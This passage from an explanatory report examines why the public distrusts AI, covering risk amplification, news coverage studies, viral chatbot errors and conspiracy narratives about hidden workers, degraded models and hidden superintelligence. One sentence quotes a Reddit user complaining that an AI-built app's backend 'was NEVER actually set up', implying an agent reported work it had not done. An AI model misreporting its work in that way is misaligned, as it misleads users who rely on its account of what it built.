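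People then interpret what reaches them and act on it, which can lead to lost sales, new regulations or lower trust in an institution. Other people react to those effects in turn. Kasperson and colleagues compared this to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. They thought radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident still led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. In another example, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. Companies that sell "AI" share a reputation in much the same way.

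According to Kasperson and colleagues, information is more likely to amplify a risk when there is a lot of it, when experts dispute it, and when it is dramatic or calls up powerful images. An event's "signal value", or what it seems to reveal about the future, also matters. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can suggest that nobody has the technology under control. Google's AI answer about glue is more like the reactor accident because it did little direct harm but suggested that Google couldn't predict its own product's output.

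A follow-up with a similar title, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events. It concluded that amplification strongly affected the events' social and economic consequences, but that the amount of amplification was systematically related to the hazards themselves, so public reactions were not arbitrary. The framework is better at explaining a reaction afterwards than at predicting one, and an AI company can't use it to predict which future errors will become famous. Its creators described it as a first step towards a theory.

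AI may already be having indirect effects. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and warned that it could deprive AI companies of computing power. But residents also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity prices, so the cancellations are weak evidence of what people think of chatbots.

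### Whose claims reach the news

Early research on AI news mostly criticised journalists for amplifying companies' promises. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The summary states that a third of the articles were based on industry sources, but the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the same figure as industry's share of all the different sources quoted. Industry sources outnumbered academic ones by nearly two to one.

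More recent counts also show companies dominating the coverage. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles about AI from early 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. A few executives get most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring firm Carma, found that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. When one of these men makes a forecast that turns out to be wrong, many people will have heard it.

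Journalists can quote companies without believing them. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three trained students code 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The students recorded whether each article gave more prominence to benefits or costs, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed.

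| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call its inventor, and one covering police surveillance will call a campaigner, so the subject could determine both the sources and the tone.

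Most of these articles contained no extravagant language, and disappointment with AI was more common than hype. Just over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Grand promises usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Readers of these newspapers could therefore have learned to doubt AI well before the Gemini video or Apple's campaign for Siri, which helps explain why distrust is older than the best-known false claims.

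Business coverage can be much more positive about AI. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) hand-coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 and found that 47% presented AI positively and 21% negatively. The most common subject was companies' strategy and positioning, and few stories covered companies that made little or no use of AI. A manager who read only this coverage might conclude that every competitor was already using AI successfully.

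These figures are only an indirect measure of how often journalists check claims, because a reporter can quote a critic without trying the product. The British study found that journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to a problem, and Vestergaard and colleagues urge reporters to investigate companies' promises in practice. The Verge did this with Microsoft's advertisements, but it takes much longer than repeating an announcement.

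### How coverage of harms has changed

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles about AI's risks rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. If heavy coverage makes people more worried about a risk, this could help explain the jump in concern that Pew measured after ChatGPT's release. But concern soon stopped rising while coverage kept growing, so either the effect wears off or something else caused the jump.

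Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined which AI harms the news covers. They collected 31,252 freely available articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify and classify the negative effects of AI described in them. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes job losses, received the most coverage. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as overreliance, received less. This resembles the surveys in which more people worried about jobs than about anything else, although the news may reflect those worries as much as cause them.

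People describe harms more directly on social media. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that complaints about AI spiked after companies released or updated particular models. As people gave AI agents more to do, they also posted more about security and privacy. One user complained that "the backend was NEVER actually set up", meaning that the hidden part of the application that stores and processes data didn't exist.

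*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how news organisations, the research press, Reddit and TikTok discussed language models in health. It found that mentions of risks to information quality grew overall, but hardly anyone explained that these models generate text. Without that explanation, people will struggle to understand how a system can give useful medical information and also invent a source.

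#### Is AI news unusually negative?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI from English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They did the same for 4,000 articles that turned up in the search for AI news but were mainly about something else. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024.

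In North America, an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles about the other subjects in the sample were even more negative, at 41%, so American and Canadian journalists were not singling AI out. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as the need for scepticism or the danger of greed. The gap shrank to 5 points when the researchers compared articles with the same tone.

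That adjustment may be too strong, because a story about an AI system that harms people is likely to be both negative and cautionary, so adjusting for tone removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The two models' results for the most common moral keywords also matched only moderately, although human readers judged most of the keywords relevant. The comparison of AI news with other news doesn't depend on those keywords, and it is a good reason not to blame distrust on journalists being especially hostile to AI.

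Some critics now think reporters are too willing to repeat the industry's fears. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of letting technology companies persuade it to publish exaggerated warnings of doom. In this version of the charge of fear-based marketing, journalists distribute the marketing for free. Both this criticism and the one from 2018 are about reporters who publish what powerful companies tell them without checking it.

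Exaggeration can also begin before any journalist is involved. On 9 October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, announced in a press release headline that ten minutes of using AI erodes people's persistence. Two days later the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the press release on the social network Bluesky. Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, admitted that the headline had delighted her because it was exactly what she wanted to believe. People who already distrust AI are unlikely to examine such a headline closely before sharing it.

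### How much can one article change?

Palm and colleagues tested the effect of news articles in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, they randomly assigned American adults to read an invented news article about AI's benefits (829 people), one about its risks (877) or only a short definition of AI (1,330). Both articles were about 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the definition alone.

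| What participants rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | not significant | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | not significant | −0.22 |
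| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | not significant | +0.31 |

(The figures in the second and third rows are identical in the published text, possibly because of a copying error.)

These effects are substantial for a few minutes' reading. The article about risks had two to three times as much effect as the one about benefits on the first three measures, and it also reduced trust in science. But the researchers used only one article of each kind, and the one about risks may simply have been more persuasive.

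The comparison with the definition also has a weakness. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with their article, but couldn't remove equally impatient people from the group that had no article. The two article groups are easier to compare with each other, and their views of AI's effects differed by 1.2 points.

Shorter messages have had less effect. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people supported developing AI when they read no message about it, 59% when they read one positive sentence and 55% when they read one negative sentence. In the Zurich experiments, the headlines about extinction also had only small effects.

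All these studies measured opinions immediately after participants finished reading. Participants in Palm and colleagues' experiment also saw only one side. People who follow the news usually see both, so the effects might partly cancel out. The articles covered AI's benefits and risks in general, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people read that a product has failed to do what the company promised.

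### The life of a viral error

Around 2013, a Reddit user jokingly suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and about a week later a screenshot of an overview repeating the advice spread on the social network X, along with the discovery that it came from the 11-year-old Reddit comment.

News organisations reported the story within a day or two. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, made a pizza with glue and ate some of it. Google told journalists that the examples came from uncommon searches and didn't represent most people's experience. On 30 May Liz Reid published the company's explanation and described its changes, including limits on the use of satire and jokes.

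In June, The Verge reported that Google still recommended an eighth of a cup when asked how much glue to add to pizza. This time the AI Overview cited Notopoulos's article, so news coverage of the error had become a new source for it.

Nobody appears to have counted how many people heard about the error and how many heard about the fix, but the error was easier to spread. The screenshot was funny and took only a second to understand, and a screenshot of the corrected search could not be as funny. News reports about the fix also had to repeat the advice about glue to explain what Google had fixed. The fix was incomplete, so the next report about it covered another failure.

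Laboratory research suggests that good information may not easily correct claims that have already spread. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a subject and found that it became more negative as they passed it from person to person, especially when the subject was frightening. Showing people the original balanced information again did not remove the bias. Pizza is a less frightening subject than those in the experiment, so the result is only suggestive here.

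Reid said Google had never produced some of the answers attributed to it, including ones about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. People who heard about those answers may distrust Google partly because of errors it didn't make.

### Why ordinary answers don't spread

Reid also noted that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer went viral. People who look for ridiculous answers test the product in an unusual way and share only the results that are ridiculous enough. Companies likewise publish only the demonstrations that impressed them.

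Kasperson and colleagues noted that the media give rare and dramatic risks too much coverage, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death follow the amount of coverage each one gets. Readers make similar choices when they share articles. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman analysed nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and found that readers were more likely to email those that provoked awe, anger or anxiety. A brilliant AI demonstration can provoke awe and a dangerous answer can provoke anger or anxiety, but a routine correct answer, such as a train time, provokes none of these.

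An example with invented numbers shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose an AI system gives a million answers a day, of which 1,000 are absurd errors, 1,000 are spectacular successes and the rest are unremarkable. Users share one in 100 of the absurd and spectacular answers, but only one in 100,000 of the rest. They would then share roughly ten answers of each kind a day, so a third of the posts would show an absurd error, although only one answer in 1,000 was absurd.

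Someone who judged the system by these posts would think it far more erratic than it is. If the company halves the rate of absurd errors while the number of answers doubles, users will still post ten absurd errors a day, so people will see as many failures online as before. Rapid growth in the use of AI could therefore help sustain distrust even as products improve.

Selective sharing can also make a bad product look better than it is. Most wrong answers are dull, and few people would share a slightly outdated tax rule. People who know AI's mistakes mainly from social media may learn to watch for absurd advice, such as putting glue on pizza or eating rocks, but not for the plausible errors that are more likely to mislead them.

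### Do people think AI is overhyped?

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that, in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, only 21% said people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% said a smaller deal and another 36% said descriptions of it were about right. This suggests that news and advertising have not left most Americans feeling that AI was exaggerated.

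Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast host Wiblin that she had half expected people to feel saturated, since she seemed to read 17 headlines about AI every day. She also once described the 36% as people who thought AI was a smaller deal than it "should be", but the answer options published by Pew Research Center (2025) read "than it really is". Her wording would suggest that AI deserves more attention, while the published wording means that descriptions of AI understate it.

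The published table of answers also gives slightly higher figures, with 22% for a bigger deal and 38% for each of the other two. The two sets of figures agree if Pew asked only about 95% of its sample, perhaps leaving out people who had never heard of AI, because 95% of 38% is about 36% and 95% of 22% is about 21%.

Whichever set one uses, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that most Americans distrust AI because they think its importance has been exaggerated, but it doesn't mean that they believe the advertisements. The answer options don't specify who had described AI or whether the descriptions understated its usefulness or its dangers. In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, while 21% were that concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use it. Many of those who chose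 "a smaller deal" may therefore have been thinking of harm. Someone could reasonably have given that answer while believing that Apple had exaggerated what Siri could do, if they also thought that most people underestimated what AI would do to jobs.

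## Conspiracy narratives about AI and what feeds them

Some people suspect that AI products fall short of their advertisements because the companies are hiding something, such as low-paid workers who do the AI's job, or a machine far more powerful than anything on sale. Explanations like these, which attribute events to a secret, coordinated plan by powerful actors, are conspiracy narratives.

Some conspiracy narratives are true. Volkswagen secretly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. In 2014 American researchers reported that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and the company admitted the deception the following year. Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs, writes in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (2026) that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding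 information or serving their own interests. He thinks people go much further when they believe the companies are developing AI to eliminate jobs and make everyone depend on a basic income from the state.

### Telling a plot from a justified suspicion

One test of a conspiracy theory is how many people would have to keep the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1% chance of exposing the plot in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all N insiders keep the secret for a year is 0.99^N, which is about 90% for ten people and 5% for 300. A few executives could therefore hide false accounts for years, but a secret shared by thousands of engineers at competing companies should come out quickly.

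It also helps to ask whether the account predicts anything that could turn out to be false. Anyone who suspected Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests could predict that its cars would pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, and a road test could have cleared the company.

The third test is how believers treat evidence against the plot. Someone who becomes more suspicious when a company denies a plot should become less suspicious if the company doesn't deny it. Suppose she puts the chance of a plot at 30% and the chance of a denial at 80%. If a denial would raise her estimate to 35%, silence must lower it to 10%, because 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10% = 30%. If both a denial and silence would make her more suspicious, she isn't treating the company's response as evidence.

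People who believe in a conspiracy can still change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%. The third test is therefore a better guide to how someone is arguing than to whether they can be persuaded.

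### The AI is really hidden workers

The Mechanical Turk, built in 1770, seemed to be a machine that played chess, but a human player was hiding inside. A few AI companies appear to have done much the same. The SEC's case against Presto Automation was about hidden human help. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand.

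Ordinary AI systems also depend on people customers never see. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed people who reviewed video for Amazon, including footage of Amazon's own workers. One reviewed up to 8,000 clips a day, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Some reviewers earned as little as £212 a month.

#### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, so they can leave without visiting a till. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 1,000 people were working on it behind the scenes as of mid-2022. An anonymous source who had worked on the technology said that every 1,000 transactions needed as many as 700 human reviews, according to Scientific American.

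The story went viral almost a year later, when Amazon was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States. By then many people were saying that workers in India had watched shoppers on camera and added up their bills. The Information itself called the episode an example of how online media distort information.

Amazon called the reports "erroneous". In a statement quoted in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, the company said staff labelled shopping data to improve the system, and software produced the receipts without anyone watching live video. It also told reporters staff checked a small minority of visits when the system had low confidence. But it wouldn't reveal how many people did this work, saying only that there were "far fewer" than reported.

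People therefore did help run Just Walk Out, but how often they did so remains unresolved. If the source was right about the 700 reviews, the system needed far more human help than its advertising suggested. But a review may only confirm the software's result, and no one has shown that people were watching shoppers live or that the software was a sham.

#### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, collapsed in May 2025. News organisations soon reported that its AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter had also reported this, but withdrew the claim in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* after its author interviewed former employees. They said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude language models.

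Builder.ai did use several hundred outside developers, in countries including India, Vietnam and Romania, but they were building customers' apps, not impersonating Natasha, its AI product manager. The company openly advertised its network of human developers in a brochure on a Microsoft website, *Builder.ai combines talented humans with innovative AI to build apps*. One of Natasha's advertised jobs was to choose the best developers for a project, according to AIwire's *Introduces AI-Powered Product Manager Natasha* (2021).

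The Financial Times traced the false claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer then shared the claim with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. The former employees had their own reputations to protect, but their account is plausible, because by 2024 a person pretending to be a code generator would have been slower than a real one and would probably have used one to keep up.

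Builder.ai may well have been hiding inflated revenue. According to figures that the Financial Times obtained and The Pragmatic Engineer quotes, the company cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 figure by the same proportion. Bloomberg's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) reports that investors had begun to suspect the founder of inflating figures. False accounts would be easier to keep secret than hundreds of people impersonating Natasha, the company's AI assistant, because only a few people need to know about them.

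One blogger responded to the story with "Dude, I TOLD you AI was vaporware!" (Crooks and Liars' *Turns Out 'Revolutionary' AI Was Powered By 700 Developers* (2025)). Vaporware is a product that its maker announces but never really delivers. Even if the 700 engineers had impersonated Natasha, that would not make AI in general vaporware. Anyone with a good laptop can download an open model, disconnect from the internet and still get answers, which no hidden worker could be typing.

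### Companies secretly weaken their models

Users often complain that an AI model has become worse since its release. Some suspect the company of replacing it with a cheaper version after the reviews came out.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in 2023, when the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could really do the task. The model's behaviour had changed greatly, but the test didn't show that it had become less capable.

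Users were right to complain about Anthropic's Claude, whose answers became worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) gives dates for two of the problems. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and worsened on 29 August. The other lasted from 26 August to 5 September and also affected a smaller model.

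Complaints at first looked like normal variation (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)). In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problem, and declared the incident over on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

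An example shows why it is hard to tell such a fault from bad luck. Suppose that a model normally succeeds at 80% of requests, and that a bug affects 16% of them and cuts their success rate to 40%. (Apart from the 16%, the numbers are invented.) The overall success rate is then

0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 40% ≈ 74%.

Someone who makes 20 requests should expect about 15 successes instead of 16. To have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically, she would need about 700 requests from before the bug and 700 from after it. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.20³, or 0.8%, so among a million users who each make three requests, about 8,000 would see all three fail. A company will therefore receive complaints of this kind whether or not its model has become worse, which makes it easy to dismiss the accurate ones.

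The evidence doesn't support the claim that Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose. The company denied it and said that heavy demand hadn't caused any of the bugs. Only Anthropic had the records needed to check this, so outsiders have to take its word for the cause. But a group of users could test the suspicion by asking the same questions at busy and quiet times. If a company cuts quality to save computing power, the answers should be worse at busy times.

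Companies also change their products openly, sometimes with little warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after users protested. People who have seen a company withdraw a model they liked have some reason to wonder what else it changes.

### Talk of extinction is a coordinated plot

Critics can argue that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies without claiming that anyone planned it. In the conspiracy narrative, the leading companies coordinated their warnings so that governments would pass rules only large companies could afford to follow. Using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain is called regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".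 He accused only Anthropic, whereas the conspiracy narrative also includes its competitors.

Companies do try to influence the rules, and people who fear AI have helped to build it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up AI's development.

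A coordinated plot would need many more participants, including academics who criticise the companies and campaigners who want to stop their research. The companies would also probably support the same laws. But when California considered a safety bill for the most powerful models in 2024, OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the narrative treats this disagreement as staged, it fails the third test, because both agreement and disagreement would then count as proof of the plot.

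In another narrative, the push for regulation comes from AI companies' enemies rather than the companies themselves. The Skeptic reports that Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Dow points out that Trump offered no evidence of such a plot.

Most Americans seem to think the danger from AI is real. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most respondents accepted that AI could destroy humanity. This result doesn't show how many believe in a plot, because someone can think the danger is real and still suspect AI companies of exploiting it.

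### AI is a hoax to inflate share prices

AI companies raise enormous sums on promises, and some of the money returns to investors when the companies buy their products. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would need huge numbers of Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all, and a majority thought companies were investing too much in it.

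People who think companies are investing too much don't necessarily believe that AI is a hoax. Investors can pay far too much for a technology that works. Shares in internet companies collapsed after 2000, but the internet kept growing.

If AI were a hoax, rival companies in several countries would have to stay silent. So would short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall and could make a fortune by exposing the fraud. AI would also fail when outsiders tested it, which the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests contradict. The hoax narrative is therefore much weaker than the suspicion that AI shares are overpriced.

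### The company is hiding a superintelligence

Some people suspect AI companies of understating what their systems can do. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery linked to a project called Q*. People online began to ask what Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had seen. The Verge reported that the board had never received such a letter.

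Q* seems to have been real but much less dramatic than the rumours. Reuters later linked it to a project called Strawberry, which led to o1, a model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

The suspicion has a sound basis, because the leading laboratories do hold stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent example. But a model that is some months ahead is very different from a superintelligence. OpenAI soon matched Mythos Preview on the British hacking test. If a company were hiding something vastly better, rather than a model a few months ahead, it would be harder to explain why competitors kept catching up with what it released.

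#### Is belief in AGI a conspiracy theory?

In the October 2025 MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) argues that the AI industry's own belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) has much in common with conspiracy thinking. AGI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". In his account, believers think that something huge is coming and that they are among the few who can see it.

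Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion whom Heaven interviewed, saw "forms of magical thinking" in how people imagine AGI (HOLO, *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue*, 2025). Vallor pointed out that AGI doesn't exist, whereas computers and the internet did when people were promoting them. Heaven thinks belief in AGI serves technology companies' interests and draws money and attention away from other problems.

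Mind Matters, a site often sceptical of AI, agreed with Heaven and added that its readers would already know better. The Genetic Literacy Project republished part of Heaven's article as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), under a headline calling that fear "just another conspiracy theory". Heaven had made the weaker claim that AGI was "a lot like" one.

A defender of the belief in AGI can reply that it involves no secret plan, which is the main feature of a conspiracy theory. AI companies announce their goal, publish some of their results and compete to get there first. A prediction of AGI by a particular date can also turn out to be wrong, which makes it an ordinary forecast, even if an overconfident one. Heaven's comparison works better against people who keep postponing the date without becoming less sure, or who treat every disappointing product as a sign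 that the real breakthrough is close. AGI's absence so far is weak evidence that it is impossible, especially when AI can already do original work in mathematics and physics.

### Who believes such things?

Many Americans are open to the idea of hidden plots. In Verasight's May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, *Do people believe hidden plots shape major events?* (2026), 30% agreed that secret plots produce many important events, 37% disagreed and the rest were neutral. A broader suspicion of powerful people is more common. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that 64% thought the country was rigged for the elite. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Americans always suspect technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

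Researchers have only recently begun to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI. *Dark Future* (Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues, 2025) presents a 30-item questionnaire developed with 788 adults in Turkey. The table shows how strongly questionnaire scores correlated with other measures, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Other measure | Correlation with AI conspiracy beliefs |
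| --- | --- |
| Anxiety about AI replacing jobs | 0.65 |
| Anxiety about AI weakening social life | 0.62 |
| Anxiety about humanlike AI | 0.56 |
| General conspiracy beliefs, such as hidden contact with aliens | 0.51 |
| Anomie, a sense that society is breaking down | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.51 is fairly strong, but the two sets of scores share only about a quarter of their variation (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI than with general conspiracy thinking. Perhaps many of the items measure fear more than belief in a plot. For example, one item is the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence and become able to rule humans. This is the closest item to the hidden-superintelligence narrative, but someone could agree with it without thinking that anybody is hiding anything.

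Graduates also scored higher than people who had only finished high school, at 3.75 compared with 3.51 on a five-point scale. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* may help explain this. It describes research in which people's thinking skills were related to belief in extremely implausible conspiracy theories, but not to belief in plausible ones. If graduates regard many of the statements about AI as reasonable concerns, their higher scores are less surprising. The survey participants were volunteers with an average age of 25 who found the survey online, so their average scores may not apply to Turkish adults in general.

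Studies of how conspiracy thinking relates to attitudes to AI give mixed results. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found that people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories had more negative attitudes to AI. But in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), trust in AI was unrelated to conspiracy belief in one experiment, and in the other, people who trusted AI more were slightly less likely to believe the conspiracy theories. In both experiments, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe them.

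Neither Lin and colleagues nor the main experiments on conspiracy beliefs about AI report whether heavy AI users hold more of these beliefs.

### Does a disappointing product create a conspiracy theorist?

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments. Participants read about an invented AI system, either a shopping assistant called ShopWise or a banking assistant called ChatBanker. Depending on the participant, the system either needed instructions or could act alone, and served either its users' interests or those of the company behind it. Participants then rated their agreement with statements, for example that governments or corporations used the system to collect personal information in order to control society, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

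| Experiment | Needs instructions | Acts alone | Serves users | Serves the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| ShopWise, 797 people in the US and China | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Both differences were significant every time, which suggests that a short description of what an AI system can do alone and whom it serves can change how strongly people suspect a conspiracy. Every average was still below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to disagree with the statements even about the most suspicious-sounding system.

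The suspicion seems to come partly from a sense of threat. Across the team's four studies, people who thought AI threatened society were more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs about it, and this sense of threat accounted for part of the effect of both descriptions. In the first study, a survey of 300 Americans, how intelligent people thought AI was was not significantly related to their conspiracy beliefs (a correlation of 0.09). If disappointment with AI's abilities were a major cause, people who thought poorly of those abilities might be more suspicious. But the survey didn't ask what people had expected of AI, so it didn't measure the gap between expectations and performance.

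The experiments can't show what happens after a broken promise, because none of the products in them failed. Some of the statements also describe things companies really do. Many people who don't believe in any conspiracy theory would agree that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals.

The best evidence that errors can make people suspect a plan comes from Jones and colleagues. Their participants judged deliberate deception about as likely as honest mistakes after an assistant had been wrong every time. But that suspicion was about one assistant, which is very different from believing that an industry is plotting.

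The gap explains some of these narratives better than others. Users who thought Claude had become worse were comparing it with their own earlier experience, so disappointment is an obvious cause of their suspicion. It is a less likely cause of the Builder.ai story's spread, because most people who shared the story had probably never used the product. A disappointing chatbot also gives people little reason to believe that its maker has a superintelligence, unless they already assume that companies keep their best systems for themselves.

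#### The rival explanation

Perhaps people who already believe in hidden plots extend that belief to AI. Psychologists have often found that someone who believes one conspiracy theory is more likely to believe another, and the correlation in the Turkish survey fits this pattern. Dow argues that conspiracy theories appeal to people who want to make sense of uncertainty, feel in control and belong to a group. AI creates a lot of uncertainty whether or not the products work.

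The two explanations can both be true. Suppose that 30% of people are inclined to believe in plots, and that 55% of them suspect an AI company of one even when its product works, compared with 5% of everyone else. If a product failure adds five points in each group, the share of all people who suspect a plot rises from

0.30 × 55% + 0.70 × 5% = 20%

to

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%.

In an example with invented numbers, the failure increases belief in an AI conspiracy narrative by a quarter, but a survey would mainly show the 50-point gap between people who are prone to conspiracy thinking and people who aren't. A strong correlation between such belief and general conspiracy thinking therefore doesn't rule out an effect of broken promises.

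A search of research up to late 2026 found no study that separates the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how inclined their participants were to believe in conspiracies, and Lin and colleagues questioned people only once and didn't ask about their experience of AI products. Researchers could run the missing experiment on claims and failures, but first measure participants' general tendency to believe in conspiracies. If the combination of an ambitious claim and a failure made even people with little such tendency suspect a secret plan, the gap would be a cause in its own right. If it affected only people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, the gap would be a trigger for them. If it affected nobody, the rival explanation would be the better one.

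## Whether the gap divides people over AI risk

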